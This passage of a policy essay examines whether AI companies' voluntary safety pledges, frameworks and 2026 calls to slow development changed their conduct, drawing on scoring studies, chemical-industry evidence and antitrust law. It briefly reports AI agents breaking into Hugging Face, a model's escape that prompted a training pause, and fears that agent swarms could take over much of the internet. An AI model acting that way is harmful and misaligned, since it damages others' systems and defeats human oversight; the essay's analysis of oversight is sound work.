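Karnofsky also thought a pause would probably fail to alert the world. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer show that the danger is low. But even a large randomized trial did not produce compelling evidence that the danger is high. He expected people to dismiss a pause at that point as alarmist.

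He preferred goals that were ambitious but achievable. Anthropic had built strong filters against misuse, and he thought the public goal had helped. Nobody knew how to meet the security goals at the higher levels in time, so those goals had produced less urgency.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Critics objected that other people had relied on the promise. People who believed Anthropic would stop at a dangerous point had less reason to oppose its building frontier models, and perhaps less reason to demand a law requiring it to stop. Some recruits may have chosen the company partly because of the promise, which is how Amodei says the race to the top works. If Anthropic could withdraw the promise as the threshold approached, all of them had relied on a weaker commitment than they thought.

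Karnofsky replied that he had never intended such policies to cause a substantial pause by one company. He wanted them to push companies to improve their safeguards, to give regulators practices they could adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. He also thought Anthropic would do more harm by waiting until a model had crossed the threshold and then abandoning the promise, because that would teach other companies to drop commitments when they became inconvenient. He thought regulators would be right to conclude that companies would not keep the risks low on their own.

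His answer is fairly convincing on the timing but less so on the broken promise, because the designers' private hopes do not change what Anthropic published. The first policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, and for more than two years the company benefited from a reputation for binding itself.

Williams and Freund thought that Anthropic had failed to correct the impression that its promise was binding, and had lost some people's trust. They also thought that Anthropic was more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks without the promise, since a report of high risk would cause less alarm than a pause. On balance they still preferred the new policy, because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause and thought it better for the company to be honest about this than to leave in place a promise it would not keep. They wanted the company to make more promises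 that did not depend on what rivals did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. They also wanted it to campaign harder for regulation, since its own argument implied that only regulation could solve the problem.

They also feared that other companies would treat the change as permission to weaken their own frameworks without publishing anything like the Risk Reports. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was revising its framework too, but it also described tighter controls on training, so there is no clear sign that it was following Anthropic in weakening its commitments.

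Karnofsky had predicted that no frontier company would slow its work significantly because of such a policy. OpenAI's pause is a partial counterexample, because the company cited its framework and accepted real delays. But it continued some training throughout and had just suffered an embarrassing accident, so his prediction has held up reasonably well.

Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise to stop in extreme cases, but it still rewrote its policy. The Seoul text allows such changes if a company explains them publicly, and Anthropic published a long explanation.

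### Bans on military use

Several AI companies also relaxed a simpler promise, not to let armed forces use their technology. Like the frameworks, these bans were policies each company had written on its own.

OpenAI prohibited "military and warfare" uses of its models until January 2024, when it deleted the phrase but kept a ban on using them to develop weapons or harm people. Meta also barred military use of its Llama models, but in November 2024 it made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. In 2018, after employees protested its work for the Pentagon, Google promised not to build AI for weapons. It removed that promise in February 2025. A year later, OpenAI agreed to provide its models for the Pentagon's classified networks.

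These bans required no difficult science. "No military use" is as clear as "no gas" in Schelling's example, and anyone could see when a company deleted the words, but companies still abandoned the bans. Military contracts brought money and good relations with Washington, and each company that accepted them made it harder for the rest to refuse. The companies may have copied one another or responded separately to the same customer.

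Anthropic also worked with the Pentagon, but in early 2026 it refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The refusal led to the public dispute that sent its app to the top of the download charts. Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause that same month.

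## Whether signing pledges changed what companies did

Signing the Seoul commitments did not stop Anthropic from dropping its general promise to pause, but one company's decision is weak evidence about pledges in general. A good test would measure what companies did before and after they signed, and compare them with similar companies that never signed. No study of AI companies appears to have done this; existing studies score what companies had published some time after signing. Researchers have made this comparison for a safety program in the American chemical industry, and much of what they found is discouraging.

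### How sixteen companies scored on the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that had signed the White House pledge: seven in July 2023, eight in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the pledge's own wording. The three indicators for red-teaming, for example, were whether a company tested its models internally, whether it used outside testers, and whether the tests covered every kind of risk in the pledge.

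A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple scored lowest at 13%. The overall average was 53%. The July 2023 group averaged 69% and the September group 45%. The table breaks the scores down by commitment, with group averages calculated from the paper's scores for individual companies.

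| Commitment | All 16 companies | July 2023 group | September 2023 group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping users recognize AI-generated media | 92% | 100% | 97% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 76% | 61% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 71% | 41% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | 75% | 38% |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 57% | 21% |
| Helping with large social problems | 35% | 43% | 33% |
| Rewarding outsiders who find weaknesses | 34% | 71% | 6% |
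| Protecting model weights | 17% | 38% | 0% |

The top score, for labeling media, is misleading because half of the companies got full marks despite making no audio or image models. The eight that made such models averaged 84%. Without the labeling commitment, the overall average would fall to about 47%.

The lowest score is also hard to interpret. Eleven companies got zero for protecting model weights, but describing defenses in detail may help a thief, and no company had promised to publish such a description. (The paper also gives an average of 23%, apparently because one chart gives Palantir full marks, while the text lists it among the eleven zeros.) Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points without publishing anything obviously dangerous, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

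Public reporting is the only one of the eight commitments that required companies to publish something, so its 64% is the study's closest measure of whether they kept their word. All sixteen companies described what their models could do, which also serves as advertising. Only five published safety evaluations of their leading model, although the pledge explicitly called for them.

### What the scores can and cannot show

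The study has no baseline because Wang and colleagues did not score the same companies for 2022. Their search for documents went back to the beginning of 2023, about six months before anyone signed, so a company could earn points for work it had finished before the pledge existed. The study also has no comparison group of companies, such as xAI or Mistral, that were developing similar models but had not signed. It therefore cannot show that signing caused any of the disclosures it measured.

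Wang and colleagues think the gap between the July and September groups more likely reflects how well the July companies' business already fitted the commitments than any effect of signing early. Six of the seven July companies belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and they had the highest scores in the study. Inflection, the only July signatory outside the forum, scored 37%, below the September group's average. But Inflection had lost most of its staff by then, so it is a poor test of either explanation.

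The pledge may have had more effect on practices that were new to the companies. At least five of the original seven already had red teams and published model or system cards, so points for those practices are weak evidence that the pledge changed anything. Rewards for outsiders who found weaknesses in AI models were much less established. The July group scored 71% on these, about as high as on public reporting, which is mildly encouraging, but the September group scored 6%.

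A company could get a full score for rewards with a narrow program, because Wang and colleagues awarded points for having a program that covered AI systems, not for how much it covered. In July 2024, Transformer reported that the programs at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded important problems such as tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told the publication that even a program with many such exclusions arguably complied, because the pledge was so vague. Five months later, Wang and colleagues gave Microsoft both available points, though the company may have improved its program in between.

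Giving a government access to models before release was also fairly new. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because they made testing agreements with the American institute in August 2024. The pledge may have made those agreements easier to reach, but signing it was not enough, since fourteen other companies had accepted the same commitment and had no such agreement by the end of that year.

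Companies' own accounts of their progress were sometimes generous. Meta counted information it had published for anyone to read as information shared with governments and other companies, and Salesforce cited a reward program without specifying that it covered the company's AI systems. Wang and colleagues gave neither company credit for these claims. They recommended that future pledges define what counts as completion and require a public progress report, for instance after six months. They wanted these reports to clarify whether companies had done anything they would not have done without the pledge.

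### What companies wrote after Seoul

One fairly clear effect of the Seoul pledge was that several companies published safety frameworks just before its deadline. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), researchers at SaferAI scored twelve frameworks on how much each committed its company to do. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each of the four areas below counted for a quarter of the total score.

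| Area | Examples of what the criteria demand | Median | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | A way to find dangers nobody has listed yet, and an account of how each danger could lead to harm | 16% | OpenAI, 32% |
| Analyzing risks | A stated limit on acceptable risk, with measurable thresholds that keep the company below it | 17% | OpenAI, 28% |
| Reducing risks | Safeguards chosen in advance, with evidence that they are strong enough | 21% | Anthropic, 41% |
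| Governance | A senior risk officer, internal and outside audits, and oversight by the board | 20% | Anthropic, 49% |

Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42 with 24%, although SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. The median was 18%, and Cohere was last with 8%. Any company could have scored 54% by copying the best existing answer to every criterion.

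The criteria are demanding. To get full marks for its limit on acceptable risk, a company would have to state both the severity of a harm and the highest probability of that harm it would accept. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not give a probability it would accept, and it scored 10%. SaferAI also wanted measurable standards for safeguards, such as a rule that attackers must succeed less than 1% of the time. No company scored above 10% on that criterion.

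The six companies whose frameworks contained all nine of METR's elements scored only 18% to 34% in SaferAI's assessment, partly because SaferAI gave little credit for wording such as "may consider".

SaferAI scored companies partly on things the Seoul pledge did not mention, such as internal audits and a senior risk officer, so a low score does not mean that a company broke the pledge. But two of the subjects it scored closely match the pledge. The companies had agreed to say when a risk would be intolerable, and all of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They had also promised to stop, in extreme cases, if they could not keep risks below their thresholds. On having a clear policy for halting development, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored 50%, and the other eight scored 25% or less. Most signatories published a document as promised, but they left its most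 important parts vague.

The three frameworks that existed before Seoul averaged 29%, against 16% for the nine that came later. This fits the idea that companies wrote more thorough frameworks when they chose to than when a pledge required it. But the early companies also had more time to revise, and Google DeepMind scored 20%, lower than Meta and G42, which both published after Seoul.

xAI's revisions show how little a published threshold may bind a company. According to SaferAI, the draft that xAI published for the Seoul deadline included specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for hacking. The final framework appeared in August without those thresholds. xAI may have had a good reason to remove them, but readers would need an explanation to tell a correction from a retreat.

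SaferAI scored only the frameworks, so a company could do well while ignoring its own detailed document, and careful practices wouldn't save a company with a short one from a bad score. Anthropic's result is also out of date because it is for version 2.2 of its policy, which still included the promise to pause.

### Grades in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for summer 2026 covers conduct as well as documents. The institute gathered evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators, including test results, whistleblowing rules and safety research. Seven outside reviewers graded each company in six areas, and each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades. The numerical scores use the American scale, on which an A is worth 4.

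| Company | Grade | Score | Signed White House pledge | Signed Seoul pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No | Yes |

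Unlike the other two studies, the index includes companies that signed neither pledge, so it allows a rough comparison between signatories and non-signatories. The four White House signatories took the top four places. They are also large American companies with much bigger safety teams than most of the others, so the pledge is probably not the main reason they did better.

Signing the Seoul pledge predicts much less. Mistral signed and came last, behind both companies that had not signed. Z.ai signed and got almost the same score as Alibaba, which had not. The comparison should slightly favor signatories, because signing is itself one of the 37 indicators. The institute attributed the ratings of the three Chinese companies largely to China's regulatory environment, which suggests law mattered more for them than the pledge did. With only nine companies, though, none of these patterns is very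 strong.

The institute campaigns for action against catastrophic risks from AI, so it is not a neutral observer. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said when the index came out that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that several of the reviewers are also deeply worried about advanced AI. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether one or two harsh reviewers pulled the averages down. The ranking is therefore probably more reliable than the letter grades, but it also depends on what the reviewers value. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies that publish their models' weights and let customers add their own safety controls.

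The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds. All four had signed the Seoul pledge. The finding is clearest for Anthropic, which had removed its general promise in February. It may be slightly too harsh on OpenAI, because the institute stopped collecting evidence two months before the company held back a large training run.

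### Members and non-members in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Five years later the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created Responsible Care, the program that Askell and colleagues compared with nuclear self-regulation. Every member had to adopt its codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing their waste, for example, but did not specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress. The association had never expelled a member for falling short, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another.

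This is similar to the AI pledges, but the chemical industry has far better data. Since 1987, American plants have had to report their toxic chemical emissions to the government, whether or not their owners belong to the association. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used these reports to follow 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size and type.

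Members polluted more than comparable companies to begin with. King and Lenox had predicted this, because a company with a poor record gains more from the good reputation that membership brings. After the program started, members improved more slowly than non-members.

The second result is less certain than the first. When King and Lenox used a stricter method that controls for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. However, that method relies on companies joining or leaving, and few did during those years. It is safer to conclude only that they found no sign that membership made companies clean up faster.

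Emissions across the industry, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. Members improved no faster than they had before 1990, while the rest of the industry improved faster than before. Someone who studied only the members would have seen them improve after they adopted the codes, and might wrongly have credited the program. The studies of AI pledges look mainly at signatories, so readers who treat high scores as proof that the pledges worked could be making the same mistake.

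King and Lenox suggested that membership could act as a smoke screen. If outsiders cannot easily tell how well each company performs, a member can gain the group's reputation without doing the work. They also suggested that the program may have drawn critics' attention to companies that had not joined. They were cautious about generalizing, since they had studied one program, and their models explained only a small part of why some companies improved faster than others.

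Later researchers had more years of data and better ways to account for companies choosing whether to join. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the program. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A different statistical method gave a smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents.

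Responsible Care may therefore have changed some behavior. One plausible reason for the difference between accidents and pollution is that an accident can destroy a company's own plant and injure its own workers, while routine pollution mostly harms other people. Members would then have had good reason to use what the program taught them about accidents and less reason to spend money on cutting emissions. A comparable AI pledge would help companies prevent failures that embarrass them in front of customers but do less about dangers that fall mainly on everyone else.

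King and Lenox hoped independent checks would make the program work better, and the association made outside certification mandatory in 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no clear average effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no statistically significant effect on accidents either.

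Outside checks may therefore achieve little unless somebody can act on the results. The nuclear industry's institute could turn to the government regulator. According to King and Lenox, it twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered the plant to shut down.

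## Agreements between rivals, antitrust law and the 2026 calls to slow down

AI companies have seldom signed safety agreements directly with each other. Governments brought them together for both the White House and Seoul pledges. Many companies would probably rather write their own policies, because they can revise those alone. American antitrust law also discourages direct agreements, and it is strictest about agreements to slow down, the promise that companies have found hardest to keep on their own.

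### Agreements and separate choices

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Suppose two companies each delay a dangerous model by three months. If each decided alone, even after reading about the other's plans, neither has broken Section 1, because they made no agreement. If their chief executives agreed on three months by phone, the delay could be illegal. Norms that spread by imitation are therefore fairly safe legally, though a court can infer an unwritten agreement from circumstances such as private meetings.

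Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal "per se", whatever the companies' reasons. They ordinarily treat agreements to limit output this way too. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause has the form of such an agreement, since competitors would be promising to stop developing and releasing products.

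Safety may be a poor defense even under the rule of reason. In a 1978 case, an association of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because a catastrophe would hurt many people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers have to consider the years of litigation that could come before such a ruling. Private plaintiffs, such as subscribers, can recover three times their proven losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials decide not to.

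Agreements on red-teaming and system cards carry much less antitrust risk, because a company that tests a model or publishes a report about it can still sell as much as before. Antitrust law is therefore a better explanation for the lack of an agreement to pause than for the lack of an agreement on, say, a minimum number of weeks for testing. Felstead argues that uncertainty about the law can deter even cooperation that a court would allow. That is plausible, but uncertainty is also a convenient excuse for a company that doesn't want to commit.

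### Coordinated pausing

The scheme that shows the problem best comes from the AI governance researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. It has five steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. Developers investigate the capability and find ways to reduce the danger.
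5. Work resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds.

Anthropic's old promise to pause had no equivalent of the third step, so Anthropic would have lost its lead to rivals if it had paused. The third step is also the main legal difficulty, because it would make one company's failed test stop another company's work. Felstead analyzes several versions and shows that the size of this difficulty depends on what makes the companies pause.

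| What makes a company pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Public pressure, with each company deciding for itself | Low, because there is no agreement |
| A separate contract between each company and one shared auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses | Substantial, because the contracts together still work like a joint restraint, but easier to defend than a direct agreement |
| A formal agreement among the companies | High, because a court might treat it as illegal per se |
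| A law that requires developers to stop at certain thresholds | Largely gone, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

A pause is more likely to last if companies commit to it, notify each other of failed tests, verify compliance and penalize cheating. Felstead observes that these features would also prove in court that an agreement existed and what its terms were. In the two-company example, early notice and a penalty are what make following a practice worthwhile. The law therefore steers companies toward the kinds of cooperation that are easiest to abandon. It also complicates any comparison between tacit norms and agreements, because companies have never been able to try the strongest kind of agreement without serious legal risk.

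Even a promise that one company makes alone can raise antitrust concerns. OpenAI's charter says that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but assisting would presumably require the other company's consent, so Felstead thinks it might turn the promise into an agreement to restrict output. He also notes that the clause has no measurable trigger, so it may never take effect.

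### Making room for cooperation

In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) suggested several ways to reduce the risk without giving AI companies a general exemption from antitrust law.

| Change | Who would act | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Congress | The act already gives joint research a rule-of-reason analysis and can limit damages to actual losses, but it excludes limits on output. The amendment would allow limits tied to a specific danger, with a time limit and review |
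| Copy the antitrust exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Congress | Companies could exchange information about AI risks as they already can about cyber threats |
| Issue new guidelines on collaboration between competitors | Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission | Companies would know that officials would weigh the benefits of good-faith safety research |
| Review a specific proposal in advance | Justice Department, at the companies' request | Companies would learn how the department viewed their plan |

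The two agencies withdrew their old guidelines in December 2024 and later opened an inquiry into replacing them. New guidelines would be the quickest of these changes, but they would not bind private plaintiffs or the states. Only Congress could make a joint pause reasonably safe from antitrust liability. Felstead preferred that Congress require developers to stop at certain thresholds, but in June 2026 he saw no sign that it would do so soon.

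The main objection to any exemption is that companies could use safety as cover for ordinary collusion. Three leading developers might agree to delay their next models, save billions on computing, and keep charging for the old ones. They could also write safety standards that a smaller rival couldn't afford to meet. Felstead takes the objection seriously. He notes that the AI industry is already fairly concentrated, and he wants any exemption to be narrow.

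Some lawyers doubt that companies need special antitrust protection to work together on safety. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The question was still open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether a coordinated slowdown should count as ordinary cooperation or needed special protection.

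### What companies have done together

Companies have cooperated mostly when none of them had to give up a product. In June 2022 Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs issued joint recommendations that language model providers publish and enforce usage rules, reduce unintended harm, document known weaknesses, and share what they learned about misuse. All three companies already had rules of this kind, so the recommendations mostly described what they were already doing.

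Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, within a week of signing the White House pledge, which called for such a body. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum publishes advice on testing and safety frameworks, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. It has no power to delay a member's launch, which makes it legally safer but limits what it can do when safety conflicts with a member's commercial interests.

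OpenAI and Anthropic went further in 2025 by evaluating each other's models. They tested only models that were already public. Felstead suggests this may have been partly because sharing unreleased models would attract regulators' attention. The companies may also not have wanted a rival to see their next product.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI issued what Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, called a "rare joint statement". While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the text Anthropic (2026) published, they had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.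 They were also strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

This is a joint act of restraint, rather like OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, but it was relatively easy to agree on. Neither company sells attacks on encryption, and both would suffer if criminals used one. They depend on the same cryptography and were hurrying to replace it in their own systems by the first half of 2027. The statement set no limit on research and defended the search for such weaknesses, arguing that stopping legitimate work would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

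### September 12, 2026

Calls to slow down had been building for months. In June the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's policy research arm, wrote that the company expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) called its language careful and slightly vague, since it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing rather than asking for a slowdown. Some signers were blunter. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction".

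Then, on a Saturday in September, the leaders of four companies spoke out within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

| Time (Eastern) | Who | Statement | Specific promise about development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models | Outside evaluators inside Anthropic |
| An hour later | Elon Musk, SpaceX | "Dario is right" | None |
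| 12:30 p.m. | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" | None |
| 7 p.m. | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The essay "points towards the right path forward", though the details need work | None |

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which had sped up progress since about the summer. The Hugging Face break-in had also convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage, perhaps by taking over much of the internet within six to 12 months. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026 he believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

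Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step and wrote that some of the coordination in the second was "legally challenging" and would need government support. He also ruled out slowing down by more than the American lead over China.

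Berkowitz wrote that the day might be remembered as the one when industry leaders "vowed to limit themselves", but the statements he quoted don't go that far. Only Amodei made a specific promise about how his company would develop AI, and it concerned who could watch the work, not how fast it went. In an interview released the same day, Altman also said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. This concrete decision might cost OpenAI money, but it didn't commit the company to any particular pace.

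The endorsements still had some value as signals. Musk had previously stayed out of calls for a slowdown, so the others learned something new from his agreement about a rival they had reason to distrust. Each leader now knew that the others had publicly accepted the same goal, the kind of common knowledge Askell and colleagues thought could start cooperation. By Schelling's test, though, the goal was poorly suited to tacit coordination, because "slower" differs from the alternatives only in degree. Nobody could say how much OpenAI would have to slow down to act consistently with Amodei's essay, whereas anyone can ask whether a company has embedded evaluators.

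The statements led to an antitrust suit anyway. Nine days after they appeared, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on the suit, which claimed that the four companies had coordinated to slow development, possibly to the detriment of paying subscribers. The plaintiffs may have a hard time, because publicly agreeing that a goal is good is not the same as agreeing to act on it. But according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, three of the four had been privately discussing a joint body before Amodei's essay appeared. Those talks reportedly concerned standards, not a shared pace of development, but the plaintiffs would want to know what else the companies discussed.

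### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic began to keep its one firm promise within a week. On September 18, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture, a consulting company, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. However, Anthropic kept the right to make them remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

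Unlike occasional testing, embedded evaluators can watch a model during training, talk to employees, and check whether the company follows its own rules between launches. Rivals could also learn sooner that a company had sped up, as Fudenberg and Koh suggested. But Anthropic's evaluators don't help Anthropic see what its rivals are doing, so the arrangement would support mutual restraint only if rivals embedded evaluators too.

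A few days after Amodei's essay, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR had too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. Gyges also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR had also helped Anthropic develop its first scaling policy. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks can't dismiss their supervisors.

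The later announcement answered part of this criticism, but the objection about authority still stands. A group that can publish an unwelcome report has some power even if it cannot stop a launch, and expelling it would be embarrassing. Accenture's independence may be a bigger concern than METR's, because Accenture makes money by helping clients adopt AI, and a billion-dollar joint program gives it good reason to stay on friendly terms with Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay them.

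### The White House accord and the standards body

On September 29, Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is SpaceX's AI division. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that the accord says companies should have:

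1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use, including attempts to hack other systems
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the others' reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord created no new legal requirements, but Trump called it "morally binding". Deutscher (2026) noted in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the signers already followed several of the practices, as with the 2023 White House pledge. The commitments to an outside auditor and a board committee went further than earlier pledges. None of the four layers limited the pace of development, which had been the subject of Amodei's essay 17 days earlier.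 Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

The standards body was a more ambitious idea. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Meta was not on board, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump against the plan (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026). Later that month, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies had first wanted federal oversight but now planned to set up the body themselves. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety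 Group Takes Shape*).

Their model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. FINRA works because the law generally requires brokers to belong to it, it can fine or expel them, and a government agency supervises it. A voluntary body without government backing would be more like the chemical industry's Responsible Care. It would also face the full antitrust problem if it tried to punish a member by restricting what that member could sell.

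### What had changed by December

In November, Amodei outlined a second set of Anthropic proposals, for legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing of frontier development generally. He said Anthropic had taken first steps toward following the framework voluntarily and hoped to formalize them over time. He still considered stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. Like the promise to pause that Anthropic had dropped in February, these steps were voluntary, and Anthropic could revise them alone.

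OpenAI's record was mixed. It helped plan the standards body, signed the accord and kept to its decision to delay selling shares to the public. It also paused some training in September, but in response to a model's escape rather than to the essay. On the day of the accord, it launched many products meant to make AI more independent and persistent, including a personal assistant. Basu also noted that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors while it delayed the public sale. The launches don't prove that OpenAI ignored Altman's endorsement, because a company can release products based on existing models while slowing work on the next ones. Still, by going ahead with them, OpenAI passed up an early opportunity to show restraint.

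Google signed the accord and joined the work on the standards body, while The Information reported that it was close to releasing its flagship Gemini 4 model. SpaceX's clearest follow-up was Musk's signature on the accord, and the company was not among the three planning the standards body. So after September 12, the two leaders who had said the least that day, Musk and Hassabis, took part mainly in joint projects whose terms were loose or unfinished.

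The promise that someone could check led to action within weeks, while the general endorsements led mostly to meetings and another voluntary text. This fits the idea that clarity and visibility matter more than how many leaders agree. However, three months is a short time to judge a change of pace, and most of the evidence would be inside the companies.

### Regulatory capture and self-appointed regulators

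Late on September 12, David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". He meant that the companies wanted rules that suited them and kept out smaller rivals.

The suspicion grew when AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. Law360 reported the administration's view in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a "ruse" and proposed a structure for safety talks until Washington provided "real leadership". Critics who agreed on little else distrusted letting a few dominant companies decide together how fast their market should move.

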